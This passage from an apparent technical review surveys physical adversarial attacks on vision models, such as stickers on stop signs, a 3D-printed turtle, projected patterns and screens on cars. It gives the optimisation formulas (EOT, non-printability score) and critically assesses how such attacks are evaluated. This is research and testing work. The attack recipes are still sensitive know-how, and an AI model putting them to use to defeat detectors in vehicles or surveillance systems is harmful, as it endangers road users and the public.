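| Iterative, against YOLO | 71% | 36 | 73% | 1 |
| L-BFGS, against YOLO | 66% | 31 | 67% | −5 |
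| Other 30, unaltered | 33% | | 70% | |
| Fast gradient, against the classifier | 53% | 20 | 93% | 23 |
| Iterative, against the classifier | 60% | 27 | 80% | 10 |
| L-BFGS, against the classifier | 33% | 0 | 66% | −4 |

The iterative perturbations made against YOLO lost almost all their effect between 0.5 and 1.5 m, which is the best evidence for the claim that distance destroys such attacks. However, YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so no attack could have lowered the detection rate there by more than 28 points. The perturbations made with the fast gradient method against the traffic-sign classifier got slightly stronger with distance, and Lu and colleagues suggest that they stayed effective because they were coarser. With only 30 signs, a difference of 23 points amounts to seven signs.

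For a road test, Lu and colleagues attached altered and unaltered prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO processed two frames a second and gave similar results for both kinds of print. In one run it labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Their evidence on angle is a single laboratory observation in which, with the camera about 20 cm away, YOLO labelled an altered sign a toilet from one angle and recognised it from the rest. The researchers concluded that a car could protect itself by taking a majority vote over successive frames.

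Each of these attacks optimised its perturbation on a single photograph, so it had no information about how the sign would look from anywhere else. Lu and colleagues also conceded that their objective for YOLO was inefficient because it targeted every number in the detector's output, including the box coordinates. They left open whether an example could work under most viewing conditions.

### How EOT works

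EOT puts the changes of view into the optimisation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, each of which turns the pattern into an image that the model might receive. If $x$ is the original pattern, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the target class, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \Big[ -\log P\big(y^{*} \mid t(x')\big) + \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big) \Big]$$

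The first term is small when the model gives the target class a high probability. The second measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. Athalye and colleagues measured the difference in the LAB colour space, where equal distances look roughly equal to people. They compared the transformed images rather than the patterns, since a change on a hidden part of an object does not make the object more conspicuous. Attackers who do not mind a visible patch usually drop the second term, as Brown and colleagues did.

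Nobody can compute the average over all possible views, so each step of the optimisation estimates it from a sample. The attacker draws $K$ transformations at random, applies each to the current pattern, and calculates the loss $\ell$ for each resulting image. The gradient then runs back through the model and through the transformation to the pattern. If the transformation rotated the pattern by 20°, for example, this turns the gradient back by 20°, so that the gradients from all the views line up on the same surface. The attacker averages them and takes a step of size $\eta$:

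$$x' \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big( x' - \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'} \, \ell\big(t_k(x')\big) \Big)$$

Clipping keeps the colours within their valid range. The next step uses new random views. Over many steps, the changes that accumulate are those that help in most views, because changes that help in one view and hurt in another largely cancel out.

Take three candidate patterns and three camera positions, with the loss equal to $-\log P(y^*)$:

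| Pattern | Losses in the three views | Mean loss | Worst loss | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 2.03 | 3.0 | 90%, 5%, 5% |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 82%, 82%, 14% |
| C | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 45%, 41%, 37% |

An attacker who optimises only for the first view chooses A, which fails from the other two. An attacker using EOT chooses B, because it has the lowest mean. An attacker who wants the best worst case chooses C.

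A lower loss doesn't always mean more successes. B certainly succeeds in the first two views, since no other class can exceed 82%. C succeeds only where no rival class gets more than about 40%, so it might work in all three views or in none. A paper that reports only the average loss or average confidence therefore doesn't establish the attack success rate.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each towards a random target class, and tested each on 1,000 random changes of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. Inception-v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of these tests on average. Next, they optimised the surface colours of ten virtual objects for 20 target classes each. Over 100 random poses per object, the average was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, and a minority of the objects did much worse. Both tests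 drew views from the same distribution used in the optimisation, so they measure how well EOT optimised for that distribution.

For the physical test, they printed a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around the objects and moving them.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
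|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time, so nearly all of these errors came from the pattern. When the classifier did not give the turtle the target label, it often chose a related one such as "revolver" or "holster". As an untargeted attack, the turtle would have scored 98%. The photographers chose the viewpoints by hand, so another selection could give a figure other than 82%.

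These objects show that a change of viewpoint does not always break a physical adversarial example, but they do not refute what Lu and colleagues found about detectors on the road. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier, which has to name the main object in a picture but does not have to find a distant sign in a street. They also hardly varied distance in their optimisation. The virtual camera moved between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, so the object's largest apparent size was only 1.2 times its smallest. Between Lu's two camera positions, the apparent size of the sign changed by a factor of three. The turtle is strong evidence about rotation but much weaker evidence about distance, on which Lu's case mainly rested. Athalye and colleagues therefore went beyond their evidence when they claimed to have demonstrated "conclusively" a practical concern for real-world systems.

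### Choosing the range of conditions

An attacker has to decide which conditions to sample, and a tester can learn a lot from that choice. Athalye and colleagues used these ranges for the printed objects:

| Sampled change | Range | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | Any | Nothing obvious |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 units | Most of the distances in a street |
| Brightness | Factor of 0.5 to 2.0, plus or minus 0.15 | Shadows and highlights that cover part of the object |
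| Each colour channel | Factor of 0.7 to 1.3, plus or minus 0.15 | Coloured lamps that make two inks look alike |
| Noise | Standard deviation up to 0.1 | Blur and compression |
| Background | One plain colour | Other objects |

The turtle fooled the classifier in front of real backgrounds and under quite different lamps, so a crude simulation can be good enough. But Athalye and colleagues point out that EOT does not guarantee success outside the chosen distribution of transformations.

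A pattern optimised over a wider range of transformations must work in more views, and Athalye and colleagues found that it generally needs a larger visible change to do so. If the range is too wide, no pattern works at all, as in their extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Cheng and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when exaggerated changes of colour and noise ruined their attack. Of the changes that attackers usually sample, geometric ones contribute most to an attack's success.

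The distribution of samples within the range also matters. If an attacker samples distances evenly from 5 to 40 m, only one sample in seven falls between 5 and 10 m, although the patch's apparent width halves over that interval. The optimisation will favour large shapes that work far away, and the pattern may work poorly at close range. Sampling evenly is still reasonable for a car that approaches at constant speed, because its frames are evenly spaced in distance, but a pattern for a camera above a door needs a different distribution.

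Whether the mean or the worst case is the better objective depends on how the system uses its frames. If a car takes a majority vote, pattern B in the example above wins with two views out of three. If a single detection is enough to trigger an alarm, B fails whenever the camera reaches the third position. An attacker can then solve

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{t \in T} \; \ell\big(t(x')\big)$$

in which each step improves the pattern for whichever condition currently hurts it most. Wei and colleagues used this idea when they searched for the camera settings that weakened their patch. Its drawback is that one hopeless view can take over the whole optimisation. A patch turned by 85° keeps only 9% of its apparent width, and no choice of colours will help much there.

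In practice the two objectives are more similar than they look. With the logarithmic loss used here, each view's gradient with respect to the target class's score (before conversion into probabilities) is proportional in size to $1 - P(y^*)$. For pattern A, this is 0.10 in the first view and 0.95 in each of the others. Each failing view's gradient is therefore about ten times as large as the first view's, even though the attacker is only averaging.

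### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) returned to stop signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They doubted that artificial transformations capture every physical effect, so they also optimised over photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. Athalye and colleagues objected that this requires taking and preparing many photographs for every attack. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to solid objects, because a photograph does not show how each point on the surface maps to the image.

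Their objective has three parts:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \, \| m \cdot \delta \|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i} \, J\Big( f\big(x_i + T_i(m \cdot \delta)\big), \, y^{*} \Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $m$ a mask that confines it to part of the sign, $x_i$ a photograph of the sign, and $T_i$ the alignment that matches the pattern to the sign's position and angle in that photograph. The last term is the average loss over the photographs, as in EOT. To decide where to put the stickers, they first optimised a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. They then put the mask where the strong changes were concentrated and optimised again.

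The middle term is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had devised for eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. With $R$ as the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set that the printer can produce, it is

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

If a colour exactly matches any printable colour, one factor is zero and the colour adds nothing to the penalty. For a printer limited to the grey levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 adds nothing, a grey of 0.7 adds $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.024$, and pure white adds $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.045$. The attacker must know the printer's colours in advance. Athalye and colleagues could not, because the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, so they treated colour error as one more random transformation. Sampling that error makes the pattern tolerate inaccurate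 printing instead of restricting it to colours that print well, as the penalty does.

Eykholt and colleagues used no smoothness penalty, but later attacks usually include total variation, which treats a patch the same at 2 m and at 40 m. Including realistic blur in the sampled transformations is more precise, because detail that the simulated camera averages away at a distance no longer lowers the loss there but can still lower it close up. Cheng and colleagues' gains from a better blur model support this approach.

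They tested two classifiers they had trained, LISA-CNN on American road signs and GTSRB-CNN mainly on German ones. In the fixed tests, they placed the camera at 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) from the sign. In the road tests, a car started about 250 feet (76 m) away and drove past at up to 20 miles an hour, and they used every tenth frame of the video. The attack aimed to make the classifiers label the sign as a speed-limit sign.

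| Pattern on the stop sign | Victim | Fixed positions | Road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The comparison with an unaltered sign is good because LISA-CNN recognised the clean sign in every sampled frame of its road test. The paper's formula also counts an attack as successful only if the classifier correctly identifies the clean sign from the same place.

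The tests covered only some combinations of distances up to 40 feet and angles up to 60 degrees. The camera went beyond 30° only at 5 feet, and from 25 feet onwards it always viewed the sign head-on. Close views were sometimes harder for the attacker. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 5 or 10 feet, and succeeded every time from 15 feet outwards.

The main limitation is that a person cropped the sign out of every picture before the classifier received it. The sign therefore filled the classifier's input at any distance, and driving closer made it sharper but barely larger. Cropping removed much of the change in scale that had made the perturbations fail in Lu's tests. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced the careful crop with a partly random one for the black and white stickers, targeted success averaged 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

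A detector has to find the sign by itself. Eykholt's group shared its data with Lu's, which published a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), detectors still recognised the signs that had misled the classifiers. In December 2017, however, three of the four original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which presented patterns that fooled both the YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors. The patterns worked across whole image sequences on the computer, and some worked as physical objects, but they needed large, visible changes. By the end of the year, the disagreement had moved from whether such objects can exist to how conspicuous they must be and under which conditions they work.

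### Rendering the surface

Many attacks simulate a new view by warping a flat picture of the patch. A warp can rotate, shrink or skew the patch but can't wrap it around a shoulder, hide half of it behind a car door or put a highlight on one corner. A renderer can do all of these because it computes the picture from the object's shape, the camera's position and the light.

To be useful for an attack, the renderer must also supply a gradient. Athalye and colleagues obtained it by noting that, for a fixed pose and simple lighting, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface texture $x$, plus a constant. The whole image is then

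$$I = Hx + b$$

where $H$ records which part of the surface appears where, and $b$ contains the background. The gradient for the texture is $H^{\top}$ times the gradient for the image, which simply sends each image pixel's gradient back to the points on the surface that it came from. Points on the far side of the object receive nothing from that view and must wait for a pose in which they are visible. Because $H$ changes with every pose, rendering takes time. Athalye and colleagues used 40 poses per step and saved work by reusing up to 32 of them in the next step. The vehicle textures by Liu and colleagues, which combine several objectives, also depend on rendering.

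More recent renderers learn the scene from photographs, including how its surfaces reflect light. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, use one to attack with a projector, which throws a faint pattern onto an ordinary object. They photograph the object from 18 positions under several projected images. From these photographs they fit a model made of many small, soft-edged discs, each with its own position, direction, colour and roughness. For any pattern and camera position, the model predicts each pixel as

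$$\hat{I} = \text{clamp}\Big( (L_{out} + L_{amb})^{1/\gamma_c}, \; 0, \; 1 \Big)$$

where $L_{out}$ is the projector's light after reflection from the surface, $L_{amb}$ is the remaining light in the room and $\gamma_c$ describes the camera's brightness curve. The clamp reproduces clipping in bright areas, so the optimisation takes some of the damage from strong light into account.

Han and colleagues then average the attack loss over all 18 positions and three classifiers, and add a worst-case rule. The optimisation keeps strengthening the attack while any classifier in any view is below a set confidence. It makes the pattern fainter only when every classifier reaches that confidence in every view and the change has reached a set size. They tested the result on five real scenes, each from 20 new camera positions.

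| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA, which models one view | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA, which models one view | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA, a separate pattern for each classifier | 67.1% | 21.8% |
| VIPA, one pattern for all three classifiers | 74.9% | 32.0% |

The untargeted column probably overstates the attack's effect, because it includes every label that differs from the one a classifier gave most often under plain grey light. The classifier would have labelled some of those views differently even without an attack. This hardly affects the targeted column, where VIPA succeeded in about a third of the trials.

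A further experiment isolates the number of views. On three new scenes, Han and colleagues changed only how many camera positions entered the average:

| Views in the optimisation | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

This is good evidence for averaging over views, because the victims, the scenes and the renderer stayed the same. Targeted success was still rising at 18 views. The pattern became slightly more visible as the number of views grew, as Athalye and colleagues had observed. The figures for 18 views are higher than those in the main test, but the two tables are not comparable because the scenes differ. For the one scene whose camera positions the paper lists in full, the test cameras were between 0.63 and 0.75 m away and up to 57° to the side. As with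 the turtle, the distance varied very little compared with the angle.

The method needs an object that stays still, since a slight movement misaligns the projector and the surface. Dark objects absorb too much of the light, and the leaves of a potted plant hide one another in ways that the model fails to reconstruct. Some targeted attacks also failed with both VIPA and the earlier methods, such as trying to get a teddy bear classified as sunscreen.

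Optimising over many poses can also make objects easier to recognise. *Unadversarial Examples*, a 2020 paper by Hadi Salman, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, optimised patches to raise the score of an object's correct class, and these patches helped recognition over varied poses. This is easier than an attack because the object itself supports the correct label, whereas an adversarial patch has to outweigh that evidence. The result shows that a surface pattern can influence a model consistently from many sides, but it is a poor guide to the range of views over which an attack will work.

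### Optimising in front of a real camera

Every simulation omits something, so some attackers optimise the pattern using photographs of the real scene instead. Printing a new patch for each of a thousand steps would be impractical, but a projector can change the pattern at once. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PAPLA that does this. At each step, a projector displays the current patch on the object, a camera photographs the scene, and an existing attack algorithm updates the patch from the detector's response to the photograph. Software cannot differentiate through real ink, lenses and lamps, so any method of this kind must approximate the step from the photograph back to the pattern.

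They first measured how much of a patch's effect was lost in printing. On five objects, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch added digitally and 0.90 with the same patch printed, even though the printer cost about $35,000. They attribute the loss partly to differences between the digital patches and their prints, which they found in 99.34% of the pixels. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because 78.26% of the pixels also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart.

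They then compared printed patches with projected ones, using YOLOv3, an attack called DPatch and a 33 cm model car. Their camera has two lenses, and they report both the confidence through one lens and the higher of the two lenses' confidences.

| Object | Printed, one lens | Projected, one lens | Printed, higher of two | Projected, higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
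| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The projected patches did much better than the printed ones, but the two sets differed in both how they were made and how they were displayed. The printed patches came from a simulation and reflected the room's light, while the projected ones came from the physical loop and added their own light, some of which spilled onto the surroundings. By one measure of overall change, the projected patches altered the picture about four times as much as the printed ones. Projecting the patches from the simulation would have shown how much of the improvement came from the physical loop.

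The columns for two lenses also suggest that a loop of this kind can fit its pattern narrowly to one viewpoint. Taking the higher of the two lenses' scores can never give a lower result than using one lens, but for the car it raised the score from 0.16 to 0.59, even though both lenses sit in the same housing.

Biton and colleagues also varied the projector, room light, distance and angle, testing three values of each in 81 runs. The median fall in confidence was 45.5% when the camera faced the car, and 10.5% and 6.3% when it stood 20° to either side. The median fall was 0.65% at 0.5 m, 15.9% at 1 m and 76.5% at 1.5 m. They conclude that distance helps the attack within this range. But beyond 1.5 m YOLOv3 did not detect the model car even without a patch, so the strongest results come from the limit of the detector's range. They also appear to have optimised a new patch for each combination.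 If so, the 81 runs show the conditions in which the loop can find a pattern, not the range of conditions in which any single pattern works.

Outdoors, the loop reduced the detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0 and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39, with large fluctuations. The effect depends heavily on the colour of the surface. Confidence fell by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by 45% on a blue cup. The attacker also needs a static object and a clear line of sight, and passers-by may notice the projected light.

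EOT covers many views but relies on an imperfect model of the camera. The physical loop uses the real camera, but only from the positions where somebody puts it. An attacker could combine the two by moving the camera during the optimisation and averaging the results, but this would require far more photographs. As a compromise, VIPA photographs the scene from a limited number of positions and uses a fitted model for the rest.

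### Changing the pattern with the camera's position

All the methods so far look for one pattern that works for every view. In 2020, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues avoided that compromise in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* by attaching flat screens to several parts of a car and showing a different set of patches for each camera direction. In the three-view example, this amounts to using pattern A for the first view and a separate specialised pattern for each of the other two.

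They optimised each set against YOLOv2 on photographs of the car from one direction, placing the patches exactly within the borders of the screens. They also varied brightness, contrast and noise at random, because screens reflect the sun and the surroundings. As the camera moved around the car, YOLOv2 failed to report a car in up to 90% of the video frames. Patches made for one model of car worked on another in up to 71% of the frames. Labelling the car as a truck or a bus would hardly change how another driver reacts, so they also rewarded labels with unrelated meanings, and reached a success rate of up to 72%.

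The attacker must locate the camera and switch to the right patch in time. Hoory and colleagues did not build a sensor to locate the camera and switched the patches by hand while filming, so they tested the patterns but not a complete attack. If two cameras watch the same screen from different directions, the screen can show the right patch to only one of them.

A tester is then evaluating the whole system of screens, sensor and stored patches, and a single frame with one patch gives little evidence of how well the system works. The screens also cover parts of the car, so a fair baseline is the same car with the screens attached and showing an ordinary picture, filmed along the same path.

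## Measuring where a fixed pattern works

Screens on a car can change their pattern as the camera moves, but a printed patch stays the same. A tester can therefore map the conditions in which it works, which is its operational envelope. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, write the envelope as

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is one combination of viewing conditions, $\Theta$ is the range of conditions in the test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Noise can change the result between two frames taken from the same position, so testers group similar conditions into bins and estimate a success rate for each bin.

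### Setting up the trial

Before taking any test pictures, the tester chooses one finished pattern and fixes its file, printed copy, size and position on the object. Making ten patches and reporting only the one that did best in the test overstates how well the attack works, because part of that patch's lead is due to luck.

The intended use determines which ranges of angle, distance and light to test. Suppose a road sign stands 3 m to the side of a car's path and faces straight down the road. The camera sees it at an angle of 4° from 40 m away, 17° from 10 m, and 45° only from 3 m, so a trial can leave out oblique views from far away. A camera in the corner of a shop needs different ranges because it sees people from above and from all sides at a few metres. The lighting should also match the site, for instance direct sun, shade and street lamps at night, and the camera should keep the exposure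 settings it uses in service.

The tester then records the scene without the pattern, using the same positions, lights and camera settings. A blank sheet the size of the pattern is a useful extra control. Comparing the error rates with and without the pattern gives the attack gain for each bin. A good report gives the success rate, gain and number of images for every bin.

The gain can't exceed the share of views in which the detector finds the bare sign. If a detector misses the bare sign in 70% of views and the sign with a patch in 90%, the gain is only 20 points, even though the patch has removed two thirds of the detections. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) counts only the signs that a detector finds without the patch and reports the share of them that it loses when the patch is added. This shows the strength of the patch more clearly in difficult views, but readers still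 need the baseline to know how many signs the detector was already missing.

### Errors without any pattern

Classifiers mislabel ordinary objects from many viewpoints. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) rendered 100 detailed 3D models of objects such as chairs and traffic lights from 100 random viewpoints each, with no adversarial pattern. The classifier ResNet-50 mislabeled 53.98% of the images, and ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, mislabeled 47.52%. An untargeted pattern with a 55% success rate against ResNet-50 over the same viewpoints would therefore add about one percentage point to the error rate.

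Dong and colleagues then searched for the worst viewpoints. For each object they looked for a distribution $p$ of viewpoints $v$ that solves

$$\max_{p} \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda \, H(p) \Big\}$$

where $R(v)$ is the rendered image, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The entropy $H$ grows as the distribution spreads out, so a larger $\lambda$ favours a wide region of bad viewpoints over a single one. Without the entropy term, the search settled on regions where the horizontal angle had a standard deviation of 4.6°, and ResNet-50 misread 92.01% of the images. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the standard deviation rose to 21.6° and the misreading rate fell only to 88.79%. The bad viewpoints are therefore not isolated accidents that a tester would rarely meet.

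The search also worked on real objects. Dong and colleagues built 3D models of eight objects from phone pictures, searched for a viewpoint likely to cause errors on each, and filmed the real object from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of the objects in 81% to 100% of the video frames. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

The viewpoints found for ResNet-50 also misled nine other classifiers on 59.62% to 90.37% of the images, so an untargeted attack can appear to transfer well when the viewpoint causes most of the errors. Dong and colleagues turned the images into a test set called ImageNet-V and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most of them labelled 70% to 80% of natural views correctly, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V.

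*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for finding too little variety among bad viewpoints, so ViewFool's results do not cover all of them. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that classifiers improved significantly after training on a wider variety of bad viewpoints. Because training can change the baseline, a tester has to measure it again for each victim model. The baseline matters most for untargeted attacks and for attacks that hide an object.

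Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, also show why a blank control is useful. They placed a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas and stuck patches 2 inches (5 cm) wide on the sheet, all designed to hide the vase from the detector YOLOv2. They recorded 500 frames in each of 20 conditions, which combined five distances, two lamps and two positions of the vase relative to the patch. Their overall score is the attack gain averaged over the conditions.

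| Sheet in front of the vase | Average attack gain (points) | Lead over white paper (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch optimised on two photo collections, against the class score and the object score | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Patch optimised on one collection, against both scores | 42.4 | 18.3 |
| Patch optimised on one collection, against the object score only | 13.5 | −10.6 |
| White paper | 24.1 | |

One of the three optimised patches did worse than plain white paper. It would have looked like a weak but working attack if it had been compared only with the bare vase.

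The averages also combine very different results. At the closest distance under the LED lamp, YOLOv2 never found the bare vase in 500 frames, but it found the vase in every frame when a sheet of white paper stood in front of it. The gain in that condition was −100 points. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that the detector handles very large objects badly and that the sheet gave it useful context.

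### Photographs, overlays and simulators

A full physical trial is slow, so researchers have built several substitutes.

| Method | What comes from the real world | What the tester can vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of printed patches | Everything | Only what somebody goes out and photographs | Few pictures for each condition |
| Realistic overlays | The scene, the object and the camera | The patch | One viewpoint for each photograph |
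| Simulators | Usually nothing in the picture | Viewpoint, weather, light and traffic | The scene may not match any real place |
| Reconstructed scenes | The shape and colours of one place | Viewpoint and patch | Errors in the reconstruction |

For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues photographed printed patches in public places, with natural variation in position, distance, light and angle. The patches are designed to make three detectors report nonexistent objects from ten categories. According to *Segment and Complete* (2021), which adds exact outlines of the patches, the set has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches.

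The *APRICOT* photographs capture all the effects of printing and a real camera on a pattern, but there are only about 17 per patch. Dividing them by three distances, three angles and two kinds of light would make 18 bins, with less than one photograph of each patch per bin. Pooling all the patches gives about 56 photographs per bin but mixes strong and weak patches. *APRICOT* can therefore show whether a set of patches works at all in ordinary pictures, but not the range of conditions in which any one patch works. Testing a new attack would also require a new set of photographs.

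REAP avoids this last problem by adding patches to photographs with software. Hingun and colleagues prepared 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. For most signs, they located four points on the outline and used them to compute how a flat patch on that sign would look in perspective. They also matched the light by changing every pixel value $P$ in the patch to

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

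They took $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the brightness of the real sign. If the sign's dark parts have a value of 0.1 and its bright parts 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Black in the patch becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so the patch keeps only 40% of its original contrast. The same two numbers apply to all three colour channels, so the method cannot reproduce a coloured lamp or a highlight on one corner.

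To check the result, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch. A full perspective transform placed the patch's corners with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone. This check covers the patch's position and colours, but not whether a detector reacts to the overlay as it would to the printed patch.

They then attacked three detectors with one patch for each type of sign. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled, with the attack gain in brackets.

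| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 by 10 inches (25 by 25 cm) | 15.4% (11.1) | 33.7% (15.2) | 32.0% (17.9) |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% (18.1) | 42.7% (24.2) | 35.4% (21.3) |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0% (45.7) | 72.8% (54.3) | 62.8% (48.7) |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people believed. That is fair for the two smaller patch sizes, but with the largest patches every detector failed on at least half of the signs. The patch sizes are also approximate, because the photographs don't show how big each sign is, so the researchers assumed a standard size for each type. A 10-inch patch covers 28% of the width of a 36-inch stop sign but 42% of a 24-inch one.

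Simpler overlays gave much higher success rates. On a version of the data that groups signs by shape and size, the smallest patch succeeded on 39.2% of the signs that Faster R-CNN had detected without a patch. When the researchers pasted a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds, the figure was 73.1%, probably in part because the attacker optimised and tested the patch on the same drawing. Removing the correction for light raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the geometry had less effect.

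REAP covers a realistic mixture of viewpoints, but each photograph fixes the camera's position, so it can't be used to test one patch on one sign as a car approaches. Simulators such as CARLA, which generates virtual streets for testing self-driving software, can repeat an approach with different weather and traffic. But building varied scenes takes a lot of work, and a virtual street may not resemble the street where the system will operate.

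### Putting the patch into a reconstructed scene

AdvScene combines real places with free choice of viewpoint. Like Han and colleagues in their projector attack, Yuan and Zhang photograph a scene from many sides and use 3D Gaussian splatting to fit a 3D model made of small, soft-edged pieces. They can then render the scene from new camera positions.

The attacker optimises a patch for one picture of the scene, called the anchor view. Yuan and Zhang then transfer the patch into the 3D model. They recolour the existing blobs on the object's surface and add many small new ones to hold the pattern's fine detail. The optimisation matches the attacked picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it. It also limits how far the new blobs can move from the surface, because otherwise the patch might look right in the anchor view but float in front of the object in others. Without the optimised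 new blobs, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, because the original blobs were too coarse for the pattern.

To test whether the renderings predict real attacks, Yuan and Zhang used seven scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed a targeted patch for each object, attached it, and took about 305 photographs per scene from many positions. They then rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene, as in an ordinary image-plane overlay. The next table gives the attack success rates and, in brackets, each method's error in points.

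| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% (−12.55) | 58.55% (−4.02) |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% (+27.44) | 31.71% (+1.49) |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% (+59.66) | 0.00% (−0.19) |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% (−16.24) | 63.74% (+3.03) |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% (−1.77) | 53.40% (+4.44) |
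| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% (−11.29) | 61.63% (−5.26) |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% (−10.81) | 42.17% (+17.47) |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% (−11.91) | 34.79% (+14.55) |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% (+6.46) | 45.96% (+0.70) |

In the closest and most oblique bin, the real patch almost never worked, while the overlay predicted success in 59.85% of the views. Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay showed the patch as if it faced the camera. REAP computes the perspective from the real sign's outline, so it should be less prone to this error.

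Yuan and Zhang measure agreement as 100% minus the size of the error. The overlay scores 93.54% overall, although it was wrong by almost 60 points in one bin. It predicted too much success in two bins and too little in the other six, and these errors largely cancelled in the overall rate. Even a method that predicted 45% success for every view would score 99.74%.

The same weakness affects AdvScene's overall agreement of 99.30%, an error of only 0.7 points. If each bin counts equally, its average error is 6.3 points, which is a more realistic measure of its accuracy and still clearly better than the overlay's 19.0. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated the attack by 15 to 17 points and did worse than the overlay. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels.

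The physical results do not follow a simple rule either. Between 1 and 3 m, the patches succeeded more often beyond 45° (66.89%) than from the front (60.71%). One possible reason is that the mix of objects differed between bins. The bin beyond 45° also groups 46° with 80°, so its views may have been more oblique under 1 m than between 1 and 3 m. With seven objects, a single strong or weak patch can change a bin's success rate considerably.

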